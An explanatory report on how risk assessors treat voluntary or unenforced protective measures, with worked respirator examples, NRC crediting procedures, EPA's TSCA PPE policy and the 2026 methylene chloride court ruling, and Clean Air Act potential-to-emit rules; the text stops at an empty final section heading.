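# Whether voluntary risk-reducing practices should count in risk assessments when nobody enforces them

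## What does it mean to count a voluntary practice in a risk estimate?

A risk assessment estimates how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate often depends on what people do to protect themselves and others, and much of that protection is optional, either because no rule requires it or because nobody checks that people follow the rule. People who assess nuclear plants, chemicals, air pollution and consumer products have long had to decide how far to count such measures. People who estimate the risks of AI systems now face the same decision when developers have made their own safety commitments. The estimated risk can be too low if they count a measure in full, or too high if they leave it out.

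Suppose the air in a workshop carries a harmful dust. In this invented example, 10 of every 1,000 people who spend a career there without protection develop a lung disease, and the chance of disease rises in proportion to the dust they inhale. The workers have half-face respirators, which cover the nose and mouth. Some wear them all day, and others take them off when they get hot or want to talk. How risky is the job?

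The American Industrial Hygiene Association, a professional body for specialists in workplace exposure, distinguishes two measures of a respirator's performance. AIHA (2016) defines the assigned protection factor as the least protection to expect when trained wearers with a good fit use a working respirator properly, within an effective programme. A factor of 10 means that the concentration of contaminant inside the mask is a tenth of that outside. This factor does not account for time when the worker isn't wearing the mask. The effective protection factor includes that time, comparing the concentration in the outside air with that in the air the worker actually breathes over the whole period of exposure.

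The second figure falls below the first surprisingly fast. In 3M's *Wear time*, a manufacturer's guide, a half-face respirator with an assigned factor of 10 has an effective factor of 7 if the worker wears it 95% of the time, and 3.6 at 80%. A full-face respirator with an assigned factor of 50 has an effective factor of 14.5 at 95% and 4.6 at 80%. Those conditions would give the following numbers of cases per 1,000 workers in the workshop.

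| Credit for the respirator | Half-face | Full-face |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Partial: workers wear it 80% of the time | 2.80 | 2.16 |
| Partial: workers wear it 95% of the time | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Full: workers wear it all the time | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Every row assumes the same amount of dust but a different credit, meaning the reduction in estimated risk that an assessor grants for a measure. The full-face mask is rated to protect five times as well as the half-face one, but at 80% wear it is only about 1.3 times as good, because workers inhale most of the dust during the hours they are unmasked. The more effective a measure is, the more the estimate depends on whether people use it. An assessor who gave full credit when workers wore their masks 80% of the time would understate the risk by a factor of 2.8 for the half-face mask and almost 11 for the full-face mask.

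### Terms and formula

The row without credit shows the inherent risk, and the others show possible values of the residual risk. In *Inherently Confusing*, the consultancy Risktec defines inherent risk as the risk without controls or mitigating measures, and residual risk as the risk left after the assessor has accounted for them. Risktec warns that people use these terms loosely. Some practitioners include existing controls in "inherent" risk, nuclear engineers tend to say "unmitigated" risk instead, and several of the main international standards on risk management define neither term. In Risktec's example of a fall from scaffolding, the guardrail and harness are normally counted only in the residual risk, but an assessor may reasonably include the guardrail in the inherent risk if all the accident data come from scaffolds with guardrails and the only open question is what to add.

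Here, inherent risk means risk before any protective measure, whoever takes it. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* instead uses a definition from corporate risk management that leaves out only "direct or focused actions by management". Read literally, that definition would include the effect of a worker's private habit of wearing a mask in the inherent risk, since no manager was involved.

Two more quantities connect inherent to residual risk. The adoption rate is the share of relevant people, or of occasions, in which the measure is actually applied. Effectiveness is the proportion by which the measure cuts the risk when people apply it properly. Then:

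residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − adoption rate × effectiveness)

A half-face mask that lets through a tenth of the dust has an effectiveness of 0.9, so at an adoption rate of 80% the workshop's estimated risk is 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.8 cases per 1,000. Giving no credit means setting the adoption rate to 0, giving full credit means setting it to 1, and giving partial credit means setting it somewhere in between.

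Air-quality planners use nearly the same expression. The National Emissions Collaborative's *Instructions for Providing Control Measure Information for State-Specific Rules* multiplies a source's emissions by 1 − (control efficiency × rule effectiveness × rule penetration). Control efficiency is the share of emissions that a device or process change removes. The other two terms divide the adoption rate into two parts. Rule penetration is the share of emissions that comes from facilities subject to the rule, and rule effectiveness is how far the programme achieves its planned reductions in practice. The split is useful because a scheme that covers few firms can produce the same average as one that its members neglect, but the two need different remedies.

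How many people adopt a practice and how well it works are separate facts, but they are easily confused in the data. On effectiveness, statisticians at the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, have estimated since the 1980s that a seat belt cuts a driver's risk of death by about 45% in a car and 60% in a light truck or van. On adoption, NHTSA calculated that belts would have saved a further 2,456 lives in 2016 if every unbelted occupant aged five or over in a fatal crash had worn one. When people who survive a crash wrongly say they were wearing a belt, they are counted as belted survivors, and this error in the adoption data makes belts look more effective than they are.

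The formula also rests on an assumption about timing. AIHA allows the respirator calculation only where the concentration of the contaminant stays fairly constant. If the workers take their masks off mainly during the dustiest job of the day, 80% of the hours may be well under 80% of the dust, and 2.8 is too low. (Uneven and uncertain adoption needs more arithmetic than this one line.)

A less obvious error is to count the same measure twice. The formula works only if the figure for inherent risk excludes the measure's effect, and figures drawn from experience usually include it. Risktec gives the example of loads dropped by cranes. If the accident record comes from an industry where certain controls are standard, the recorded frequency already reflects them and is closer to residual risk, so subtracting credit for those controls counts them twice. The National Emissions Collaborative avoids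 this by treating a rule that took effect before the base year as already included in the base-year inventory and applying reductions only for later rules. In the workshop, an assessor who counted 2.8 cases per 1,000 in the medical records and multiplied by 0.28 again would report 0.8 per 1,000, which is lower than the risk anyone there has faced.

### Four kinds of measure

Legal scholars usually sort measures by whether the state compels them. Inaraja Vera's *Voluntary Regulation* defines mandatory regulation as rules that agencies enforce with penalties, and voluntary programmes as those that rely on persuasion and incentives and leave people or firms free to stay out. This distinction helps lawyers choose between policies, but it is too coarse for estimating risk because it does not show how many people will apply a measure. From here on, a "voluntary practice" means a risk-reducing measure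 that no rule obliges anyone to take. "Unenforced measure" is a broader term that covers any such measure, voluntary or legally required, if the assessor cannot count on a penalty for neglecting it.

Suppose first that the workers already wear their respirators, out of habit or because the foreman insists. An assessor can measure today's adoption rate by counting the workers who wear them. But the assessor can't be sure they will continue, and nothing outside the workshop requires them to.

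Suppose instead that the owner has announced that everyone will have a respirator by next spring. There is no current use to count, so any adoption rate is a forecast of whether the masks will arrive, whether they will be the right ones, and whether people will wear them. The owner's record on past promises may help with that forecast, but it is a different kind of evidence from seeing people wear masks.

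The law may also require respirators while many workshops ignore it. An assessor who relies on the written rule may then give full credit for protection that many workers don't have. Guidance from economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) describes a 2008 rule on renovating buildings that contain lead paint. The agency assumed that 75% of the trade would comply, based on how the construction industry had treated earlier health and safety rules. The guidance also describes drivers who put leaded petrol in cars designed for unleaded, which raised the cars' emissions and contributed to a complete ban on lead in petrol.

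Finally, mask-wearing may be an enforced duty, meaning an inspector can visit the workshop and fine the owner if workers aren't wearing masks. Enforced duties come closest to full credit, but full compliance is still a working assumption. EPA treats it as the standard case and asks for a second calculation with a lower compliance rate where monitoring, inspections or enforcement records support one.

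These categories do not reliably indicate adoption rates, since a well-established habit can be more widely followed than a neglected law. They differ in what sustains adoption, and therefore in what could make it fall. A habit might lapse when a workshop gets a new foreman, while compliance with a law might fall when the inspectors' budget is cut. Measures also move between categories, as when a promise becomes a practice and later a legal duty, so an estimate made at one stage can be out of date at the next.

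### Three uses for the same number

Whether the workshop's figure should be 10, 2.8 or 1 depends partly on what somebody wants it for.

One use of a risk estimate is prediction. A hospital planning its lung clinic wants to know how many patients will come, so its estimate should include the best guess about mask-wearing, whether or not the law requires it. The emissions planners take this view. They ask state, local and tribal agencies for rules that will change emissions between 2022 and 2038, as well as for plant closures and voluntary programmes, and they let an agency give less credit to a rule it expects people to disobey. A forecast will be wrong on average if it gives no credit to a practice that works, or full credit to one that people follow only some of the time.

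Analysts also use risk estimates to judge whether to make a rule. They measure the rule's effect against a baseline, which EPA defines as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". This means comparing the workshop's future with the rule to its future without the rule. Comparing the workshop before and after the rule could mislead, because mask-wearing might have risen or fallen anyway.

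An analyst could support or dismiss the rule by changing only how much credit to give for voluntary respirator use. Suppose the rule would get every worker to wear a half-face respirator all the time, cutting the risk from 10 cases per 1,000 to 1. With no credit for voluntary use, the rule prevents 9 cases per 1,000. With credit for 80% wear it prevents 1.8, and with full credit it prevents none.

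Giving credit for voluntary practice changes the final verdict less than one would expect from those numbers, because it lowers the rule's estimated costs as well as its benefits. If workers already wear masks 80% of the time, the rule adds only the remaining 20%. If each masked hour costs the same, benefit and cost both fall to a fifth, and the ratio between them does not change. Similarly, EPA says that the assumption made about legal compliance is less likely to turn a net benefit into a net cost when non-compliance is not systematically related to the cost of complying. The ratio does change if the workers who don't wear masks are those for whom masks are most awkward or expensive, or if the rule adds fixed costs, such as paperwork, that existing mask use does not reduce.

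Baselines should also be consistent from one rule to the next. If an analyst assumes that each of two successive rules raises wear from 80% to 100%, the analyst counts the same 20-point gain twice and overstates the combined benefits. Some analyses lack a clear, supported baseline to begin with. Researchers at the Mercatus Center scored the analyses behind 72 rules and found that four had an unclear baseline or none, and 15 more gave no evidence for theirs.

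A rule-maker's decision can also change the voluntary practice it relies on. Firms adopt protective measures for many reasons, and EPA lists avoiding regulation among them, along with public relations and legal risk. If the workshop's owner hands out masks mainly to keep inspectors away, a regulator who drops the rule because the masks are there may remove the owner's reason for providing them. The assessor observed the 80% rate under the threat of a rule, and it may not hold once that threat is gone.

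An organisation can hold two risk figures for the same plant without contradicting itself. *Treatment of Voluntary Initiatives in Regulatory Analyses* (Travers, 1999), a staff paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that engineers' risk models describe a plant as it currently runs, including its voluntary programmes. Regulatory analysis looks at future risk, so analysts have to consider whether those programmes would continue without a rule. Travers calls this no-rule baseline "a hypothetical state" about which nobody can be certain. He also reports a concern that the difference could confuse people who compare the two kinds of figure.

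The remaining use is screening for the worst plausible case. An assessor with a hundred hazards to review can't study the habits of everyone near each one. Risktec recommends looking first at inherent risk, which is the risk with no protection at all. If that risk is trivial, the assessor can set the hazard aside. Giving voluntary practices no credit suits screening because a hazard that passes stays acceptable even if nobody wears a mask. A hazard that fails needs closer study before the assessor can judge it. The workshop's 10 cases per 1,000 is a screening figure and would probably be a poor prediction of how many people will fall ill.

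Deciding what is "plausible" still takes some judgement. Risktec points out that it would be perverse to assess oil storage by assuming that the tank isn't there, although the assessor must allow for the tank failing. The same could apply to a practice so settled that it is hard to imagine everyone abandoning it. If workers have worn masks for decades, the worst plausible adoption rate may be well above zero, though how far above is open to argument. The US Environmental Protection Agency has not settled on how to treat protective equipment in its chemical reviews. It barred the assumption that workers always wear it and then, as AIHA (2025) reported, proposed to consider information on actual use.

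## How do nuclear and chemical regulators treat protective measures they do not enforce?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have changed how they treat unenforced protective measures, in opposite directions. In 1995 the NRC did not count voluntary measures in its main calculations, and its staff later moved towards counting them in part. The EPA at first assumed that workers wore their protective equipment. It stopped assuming this in 2021 and lost a court case over the change in September 2026.

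### The NRC starts from no credit

Plant operators take many safety measures that no regulation requires. Before the NRC makes such a measure compulsory, its staff estimate the rule's cost and how much it would reduce risk. Until the agency revised its guidelines in 1995, staff had no formal guidance on how to treat practices already in use at plants. Under that revision, Travers explains, staff gave voluntary actions no credit in the base case, the main calculation. They then repeated the calculation with full credit as a sensitivity test, to show how much the result depended on the assumption. The decision-maker saw both results, but the no-credit result carried more weight.

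The staff's main reason was that voluntary measures could weaken over time. An operator could relax a measure whenever it liked, and the NRC could not enforce it and might not find out about the change. A vaguely worded programme might become less strict over the years, vary from plant to plant, or survive in only part of the industry. The commissioners had worried about this kind of backsliding when they debated an earlier rule on plant maintenance. Travers expected deregulation to make it worse, because plants would have to compete harder on cost.

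Travers claims that it did not seem prudent to assume that voluntary activities would continue if the NRC decided against a rule. His reasons are grounds for caution more than evidence of failure, since he names no programme that had lapsed and does not estimate how often programmes do.

The 1995 policy also gave some credit indirectly. Under the guidelines, a voluntary programme that was working without problems did not need to be turned into a regulation. Travers calls this "tantamount to giving credit". The NRC could therefore decide not to regulate because a programme was successful, even if it gave the programme no credit in its calculations.

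### Voluntary measures are already in the risk models

Calculating risk without giving credit for voluntary measures turned out to be hard. The NRC often bases its estimates of safety benefits on probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies the combinations of equipment failure and human error that could cause an accident and assigns each a probability. Many of those probabilities come from operating experience, which already reflects existing precautions, as the crane records in the previous section did. If operators test a pump every month, although no rule requires it, an analyst who uses the pump's recorded failure rate gives credit for the testing.

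Travers admits this inconsistency. The staff's "no credit" base case often includes some credit, so part of the improvement from a proposed rule is already in the starting figure, and the rule looks less useful than it would in a true no-credit calculation. Under the guidelines, analysts were to take voluntary programmes out of the models where practical, but Travers says that adding or removing all credit "can be problematic". In the case of the pump, the analyst would need the failure rate of a similar pump that nobody tests, and that rate may not be available.

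The difference can decide whether a rule goes ahead. The NRC's *Special Circumstances and Relationship to Other Procedural Requirements*, a 2017 draft appendix to a later revision of the guidelines, includes a screening test based on damage to the reactor core that could lead to a harmful release of radioactive material. If a proposed rule would reduce the frequency of such damage by less than 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, staff should generally pursue it only if they can justify it on other grounds.

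Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain fault would cause core damage 3 times in every 100,000 reactor-years if no plant took precautions, and once if every plant took a voluntary precaution that is now common. A rule that made the precaution compulsory and added a backup would lower the figure to 0.5. The rule would easily pass the screen if its benefit were measured from the no-precaution figure, a reduction of 2.5 per 100,000 reactor-years, but would fail if it were measured from the 1 that a model of today's plants would produce, a reduction of 0.5.

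### The later procedure

By 1999 the commissioners wanted to rely more on industry programmes as an alternative to regulation, and a policy of giving those programmes no credit was hard to reconcile with that aim. In May of that year they told the staff to develop ways of making voluntary programmes dependable, including guidelines on enforcing them. Travers thought that giving no credit would be harder to defend once such a process existed. He also wanted operators to have enough incentive to start programmes.

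The staff considered reversing the 1995 policy completely, two versions of partial credit, and leaving the amount to the Commission in each case. They recommended what Travers calls "measured credit", and the NRC's advisory committee of reactor-safety experts supported them. The 2017 draft has almost the same procedure:

1. Calculate the rule's costs and benefits twice, with no credit and with full credit for the voluntary measure. Give the two results equal weight.
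2. Compare the conclusions. If the rule's benefits exceed its costs in both calculations, or in neither, stop there and report the range.
3. If the conclusion or the final recommendation changes, work out how much credit this particular measure deserves and make a best estimate.

To illustrate the steps, suppose every plant already follows a procedure voluntarily and the NRC is considering whether to require it. If no plant would follow it without a rule, the rule would bring safety benefits worth $40 million and cost $20 million in extra work. Paperwork and inspections would cost another $6 million, whether or not plants would follow the procedure without a rule.

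| Share of the practice that would continue without a rule | Benefit of the rule ($ million) | Cost of the rule ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no credit) | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| 50% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 70% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| All (full credit) | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The rule is worthwhile if the voluntary practice gets no credit and wasteful if it gets full credit, so the staff have to make a best estimate. They only need to decide whether more or less than 70% of the practice would continue without a rule. If the paperwork and inspections cost nothing, the net benefit would never fall below zero, and the staff could stop after comparing the two calculations.

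### Four characteristics that earn credit

To make the best estimate, NRC staff look at four characteristics of the voluntary measure.

**Continuing cost.** A measure is more likely to last if most of its cost is fixed and already paid, or if it costs little to keep going. A plant that has installed a stronger door will probably keep it, whereas a manager can cut an annual drill from next year's budget. (The no-credit calculation is an awkward fit for installed equipment. It charges the proposed rule for something plants have already bought, although under the same draft analysts leave past spending out of their comparisons.)

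An operator that has committed in writing to a voluntary measure is more likely to continue it, and the NRC can respond if it doesn't. Neither Travers nor the draft specifies the response. The draft says only that it should be "credible and predictable".

Staff give more credit to a measure that is uncontroversial and standard practice in the industry. They consider how long it has been in use, how well it works and what share of the relevant plants take part. The 2017 draft adds whether the measure is consistent with the industry's codes and standards.

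A planned programme earns more credit if its scope is well defined and it will start soon, so a detailed plan for next spring counts for more than a general intention to act eventually.

These characteristics answer most of the worries behind the 1995 policy. Competition on cost threatens the measures that are expensive to continue, a clear scope makes it harder for standards to slip, and high participation makes it less likely that only part of the industry will carry on. But none of the four directly covers the worry that a measure might weaken without the NRC noticing. An operator could have a written commitment, low costs and plenty of company in the industry, and still have let its programme decay. (The NRC's inspections of voluntary accident guidelines, covered later, bear on this.)

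The procedure also has no formula for turning the characteristics into a number. In the example above, two analysts could look at the same evidence, settle on 60% and 80%, and recommend opposite decisions. The staff therefore give the commissioners the full range along with the best estimate, to show how much depends on judgement.

Travers expected that even the best estimate might include credit for any voluntary measures that existed when engineers built the risk model. In its 2017 draft, the NRC still warns that analysts who reduce or remove this credit must carry the change through into the details of the model.

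### Measures that cannot be left to the industry

This procedure excludes issues of "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that the NRC must ensure at every plant. Under the draft, these issues are the NRC's own responsibility, and industry initiatives should not be used to address them. In 1999, the commissioners had likewise asked for voluntary alternatives only to regulations "not involving adequate protection".

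Part of the reason is how the NRC treats cost. When it imposes a requirement on existing plants, it normally has to show that the added protection justifies the expense. If the requirement is necessary for adequate protection, the NRC does not consider cost in deciding whether to impose it, though cost can affect how plants comply. The crediting procedure is meant to help determine whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs, so it is not needed in such a case.

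There is also a practical reason not to count voluntary measures toward the minimum. If a plant met the minimum only because of a voluntary measure, its operator could drop the measure without breaking any rule, and the plant would then be running at a level of risk that the NRC considers unacceptable regardless of cost. If the plant met the minimum without the measure, the public would lose some extra safety. An industry group that wants its programme to replace a rule therefore has to show first that the issue is not one of adequate protection.

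### Protective equipment in EPA's chemical reviews

EPA reviews chemicals already on the market under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress overhauled in 2016. It first chooses which chemicals to prioritize. It then conducts a risk evaluation to decide whether each one presents an "unreasonable risk" under its conditions of use. Conditions of use are the circumstances in which people are known, intended or reasonably expected to make, process, distribute, use or dispose of the chemical. EPA may not consider costs during the risk evaluation. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it writes a rule, which may require anything from a label to a ban.

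Unlike the voluntary measures at nuclear plants, respirator use is often required by law, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doesn't enforce that requirement. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces the limits on workers' exposure and the rules on protective equipment. EPA doesn't control OSHA's inspections, and OSHA's rules don't cover every worker.

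According to *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, EPA made assumptions about which controls workplaces had and whether people followed them when it reviewed its first ten chemicals after 2016. It based these assumptions on professional judgement and the information it had. The controls included engineering measures, working procedures and personal protective equipment (PPE), such as respirators and gloves.

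In 2021 EPA stopped assuming that workers always use personal protective equipment, and it later wrote that approach into its general procedures. AIHA's *Final Rule Outlines Changes to EPA's Risk Evaluation Process* (2024) notes that EPA said it aimed to consider the risks to "all workers" and acknowledged that many employers do protect their staff. Latham & Watkins describe the resulting 2024 rule as generally barring assumptions about workplace controls. The NRC's question about continuing cost would separate these controls, since a respirator takes some effort on every shift, while a properly maintained ventilation hood works even if nobody remembers it.

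### One chemical and 53 uses

EPA's review of methylene chloride shows the effect of no longer assuming that workers use PPE. Methylene chloride is an industrial solvent and paint stripper whose vapour can kill people quickly, and EPA also links it to cancer. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* recounts that in 2020 EPA assumed workers used PPE adequately and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 conditions of use. EPA later reported that removing this assumption would add five more. In the final revision in 2022, 52 conditions of use contributed to the risk, all except distribution in commerce.

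| EPA's finding for methylene chloride | Conditions of use |
|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk even when EPA assumed PPE | 47 |
| Unreasonable risk only after EPA dropped the assumption | 5 |
| No contribution to unreasonable risk either way | 1 |

How EPA treated personal protective equipment changed its result for about one use in eleven, but not for the other 48.

The five changed findings still had practical consequences. EPA had also begun to make one decision about each chemical as a whole. Its 2022 decision on methylene chloride did not count on workers' protective equipment, and it replaced the earlier orders that had cleared individual uses. In 2024 EPA issued a rule that prohibited 40 uses and put strict exposure limits on the remaining 13. It justified the bans partly by assuming that firms could not meet such limits.

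### Is "not assuming use" the same as "assuming no use"?

In its 2022 notice, EPA said that the decision on methylene chloride "does not reflect an assumption" that workers always wear personal protective equipment appropriately, but it accepted that workplaces could have protections in place. The law firm Sidley's *EPA Proposes Revisions to TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals* describes the policy more bluntly, stating that the agency had directed its staff to assume that workers lack adequate equipment.

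Somebody who declines to assume that workers wear respirators is making a point about the evidence and can accept that most of them do, whereas assuming that they don't is a claim about workplaces that may be false. However, an exposure calculation needs a number for the adoption rate, so if EPA declines to assume 100% and uses no other figure, it will calculate exposure at 0%. EPA (2022) used both descriptions in its response to public comments on methylene chloride. One section was headed "Baseline scenario that assumes no PPE or other mitigation measures in place", and a subsection under it referred to EPA's intention "not to assume PPE".

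Giving respirators zero credit is defensible if the result is labelled as the risk to a worker without a respirator. Such workers exist, and EPA aims to consider all workers. The figure is misleading if readers take it as the risk to a typical worker at a site where nearly everyone wears one.

### Industry's objection and the public-health reply

Industry groups say the policy overstates exposure. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, argues that TSCA requires EPA to use information about real exposures, including existing workplace protections. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2025), which speaks for small firms within the federal government, argued that EPA's 2024 changes unnecessarily burdened small businesses. The five methylene chloride uses support at least part of this complaint, because EPA had cleared them when it assumed PPE and they became subject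 to regulation after it stopped doing so.

People on the public-health side reply that the protection is less dependable than it looks. OSHA's rules don't cover some workers, including the self-employed, and some employers break the rules. Some respirators fit badly and provide less than their assigned protection factor. UCSF PRHE (2025), a research programme on reproductive health and the environment at the University of California, San Francisco, asked EPA to prohibit any consideration of PPE in its risk evaluations.

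Another argument for leaving PPE out of the risk evaluation is that counting it can prevent EPA from requiring it. If EPA finds a use acceptable because workers wear respirators, it has no unreasonable risk to regulate, so it can't write a rule requiring those respirators. States also lose some of their power to act, because EPA's finding that a use is safe overrides state restrictions on the same use, as The National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* explains. If EPA instead leaves the respirators out, finds a risk and then requires respirators in the rule, it can enforce their use. EPA said it would do this where it could, aiming for consistency with OSHA's requirements or the industry's best practices when these gave enough protection.

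That argument is strong if the rule that follows usually requires respirators, but much weaker if the rule is a ban, as it was for 40 uses of methylene chloride. A firm that already protected its workers well would then have to stop using the chemical because EPA had left the firm's precautions out of the estimate.

The exposure limits show how much depends on actual wear. OSHA allows an average of 25 parts per million (ppm) of methylene chloride in the air over eight hours, and EPA's 2024 rule set 2 ppm. Take a workplace exactly at OSHA's limit, where workers have full-face respirators with an assigned protection factor of 50. The wear-time formula used for the workshop in the previous section gives these averages for the air they breathe:

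| Share of the shift with the respirator on | Methylene chloride breathed (ppm) | Within EPA's 2 ppm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | No |
| 80% | 5.4 | No |
| 95% | 1.7 | Yes |
| 100% | 0.5 | Yes |

The result changes when workers wear respirators for about 94% of the shift. This calculation, which EPA did not do, assumes a steady concentration and a well-fitting mask. Evidence that most workers have respirators and usually wear them doesn't show whether they wear them that long, and neither does evidence that some workers sometimes go without. For a workplace like this, the answer to the two sides' dispute over whether to count PPE depends on measuring how much of the shift workers wear respirators, which can't be done by assuming they always or never do.

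### The 2026 court decision

On 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* in favor of the companies that had challenged EPA. All three judges agreed to cancel the 2022 risk decision on methylene chloride and the 2024 rule, and to send both back to the agency.

The Fifth Circuit judges called the use of personal protective equipment (PPE) "plainly a critical 'condition' or 'circumstance'" of using methylene chloride, so EPA had to consider it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary in Mondaq, *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. They added that TSCA requires EPA to consider the intensity of people's exposure, which it could not do properly without considering PPE. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the agency had "ignored widespread PPE use", as Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene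 Chloride Ruling Overturned* reported.

EPA had also said that some employees might fall outside OSHA's coverage and that some employers might not comply. According to the National Law Review article on the future of TSCA, the court found that these concerns did not justify setting aside EPA's earlier findings about workplace practice, and that the data EPA cited did not support its claim of non-compliance.

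*TSCA Upheaval* describes the technical holding narrowly: EPA must consider PPE when the record contains substantial evidence that workers use it. Here, commenters on the 2020 draft had submitted such evidence. The outcome could differ for a chemical with less evidence in its record. On this narrow reading, EPA could also consider PPE without giving it full credit. For example, it could accept that PPE use is widespread and still estimate that workers wear respirators for 80% of the shift, if it had evidence for the 80%.

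The decision also leaves the facts about safety in dispute. The judges criticised EPA's exposure limits, saying among other things that the agency had relied on a single study for each and disregarded data on deaths at much higher concentrations. Toxic-Free Future, an environmental health group, replied that the ruling would leave people at risk of cancer and death, and pointed to men who had already died from exposure. Those deaths show that protection was missing or failed in particular cases, but not how often that happens, which an assessor would need to know to give protective measures partial credit.

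### Where the rule stands

In September 2025, before the court ruled, EPA proposed revising the 2024 procedures, including the provision on exposure controls, and returning to a separate decision for each condition of use. The proposal did not immediately change EPA's published findings. At the end of 2025, in its evaluation of 1,3-butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber, EPA found that 11 of 30 conditions of use contributed significantly to an unreasonable risk to workers. According to Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation For 1,3-Butadiene*, EPA stated that those 11 findings "do not reflect the use of" PPE and that PPE might reduce the exposure.

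EPA sent the final version of its revised procedures to the White House budget office for review on 4 November 2026. The rule was still under review on 23 November, according to The Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, sometimes longer. The 2024 procedures stay in place until the new rule replaces them, even though they conflict with the Fifth Circuit's reading of the law. That reading binds only courts within the Fifth Circuit, where a challenge to EPA's rule on another solvent, perchloroethylene, is pending. Courts elsewhere have cases on trichloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride and may disagree with the Fifth Circuit.

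If EPA must now consider PPE without assuming that everyone wears it, part of the NRC's procedure would help. EPA can't weigh costs when it evaluates a risk, but it can still calculate the risk with no credit and with full credit and see whether the finding changes. On its own figures for methylene chloride, 48 of the 53 findings would stay the same and only five would need a best estimate. (The court's criticism of the exposure limits could change those counts.)

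For the five, the NRC's four characteristics give mixed support for crediting respirator use. OSHA's written rules and the evidence of widespread use favour a good deal of credit. The continuing effort weighs against it, because workers have to put their respirators on and keep them on during every shift. The fourth characteristic doesn't apply, because no equipment is pending. An assessor would still need to know how long workers at those sites keep their respirators on and how well the respirators fit.

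## What tests can an unenforced measure pass to earn credit?

NRC staff use the four characteristics to judge how much credit a voluntary measure deserves, but these are not pass-or-fail tests. Other US agencies and chemical plant engineers have set more definite conditions. Five such tests cover hazardous air pollution, air-quality planning, endangered species, consumer products and chemical accidents. Only the test for hazardous air pollution makes credit depend strictly on whether somebody can enforce the measure against the firm that applies it.

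### Potential to emit

Under the Clean Air Act, a site is a "major source" of hazardous air pollutants if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 10 tons a year of any one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination. Major sources must meet strict technology-based standards and monitor and report their emissions. Smaller sites, called area sources, face lighter standards or none. Many plants never run at full capacity, so a plant's category can depend on which limits on its emissions EPA counts.

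EPA starts from the most a plant could emit given its physical and operational design. It reduces that figure for filters, shorter hours or limits on materials only if the restriction is enforceable. For example, a hypothetical coating line that emits 5 pounds of solvent vapour an hour would emit 21.9 tons if it ran all year. The owner runs it for only 2,000 hours, so it emits 5 tons, but if that schedule is voluntary, EPA counts 21.9 tons and the plant is a major source. If the owner keeps the same schedule but accepts a permit with an enforceable cap of 3,500 hours, EPA counts 8.75 tons and the plant is an area source.

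Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* describes a similar arrangement under the permit rules for new plants. A data centre whose turbines and engines could emit enough to trigger the major-source process can avoid it by accepting an enforceable cap on emissions, which makes it a "synthetic minor source".

A plant that can't exceed the threshold doesn't need a permit limit. EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) gives the example of a plant whose owner has permanently removed equipment. EPA calls such a plant a "true" area source. A plant that stays under the threshold by running a filter or limiting its hours is "synthetic", and its owner needs an enforceable limit. The distinction resembles the NRC's question about continuing cost, since the owner doesn't need to make any further effort once the equipment is gone.

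### Who has to be able to enforce the limit?

For years EPA required limits to be "federally enforceable", meaning that EPA and private citizens could sue to enforce them. Trade associations for the chemical and oil industries challenged this requirement in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, and won in *National Mining Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995).

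After Congress amended the Act in 1977, EPA ignored even installed scrubbers and filters when it calculated a plant's potential to emit, until the same court rejected that position. In 1980 EPA began to count operating restrictions too, but only if they were federally enforceable, because it thought federal enforceability was necessary to ensure that plants ran and maintained their equipment properly. It agreed to relax the requirement in a 1982 settlement but returned to it in 1989.

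In 1995 the D.C. Circuit judges accepted that EPA could ignore controls that don't work, which they called "chimeras", and thought the law probably required EPA to do so. They objected that EPA also ignored state and local limits that did work, unless EPA had approved them and the state had included them in its federal air-quality plan. EPA said that evaluating every state and local control would be a burden and that enforcement should be uniform nationwide. The judges thought these aims were legitimate but found that EPA hadn't connected them to whether a control was effective.

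The ruling widened the range of governments whose limits could count, but it still gave no credit for purely voluntary practices. Both sides agreed that "controls" in the statute meant government limits, not restrictions that an owner chose to adopt, although the judges noted that the word could have the wider meaning. The Senate's version of the bill had referred to controls "installed and operating", which the judges took to include an owner's own measures, but Congress rejected that version.

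An enforceable limit isn't a guarantee either. The D.C. Circuit judges added in a footnote that a plant is a major source if its actual emissions exceed the threshold, whatever its owner has claimed. EPA repeated in 2020 that reclassification doesn't give a "safe harbor" to a plant whose limits fail.

This test can badly overstate what a well-run plant will emit, but it isn't meant as a forecast. An owner who intends to run the line for 2,000 hours can usually get the credit by accepting a cap above that. The owner loses some flexibility and takes on paperwork, but the regulator no longer has to guess what the owner intends.

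EPA gave no credit for an owner's restraint when it classified a plant, but it gave a good deal of credit when it predicted the effects of its own rule. A plant that becomes an area source no longer has to meet the major-source standards. If those standards had limited it to 2 tons of a pollutant a year, it might now be free to emit almost 10. EPA decided in 2020 that the law didn't let it forbid such increases. It added that it wouldn't forbid them even if it could, partly because it expected most plants not to increase their emissions and the rest to increase them only modestly.

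### Changes since the ruling

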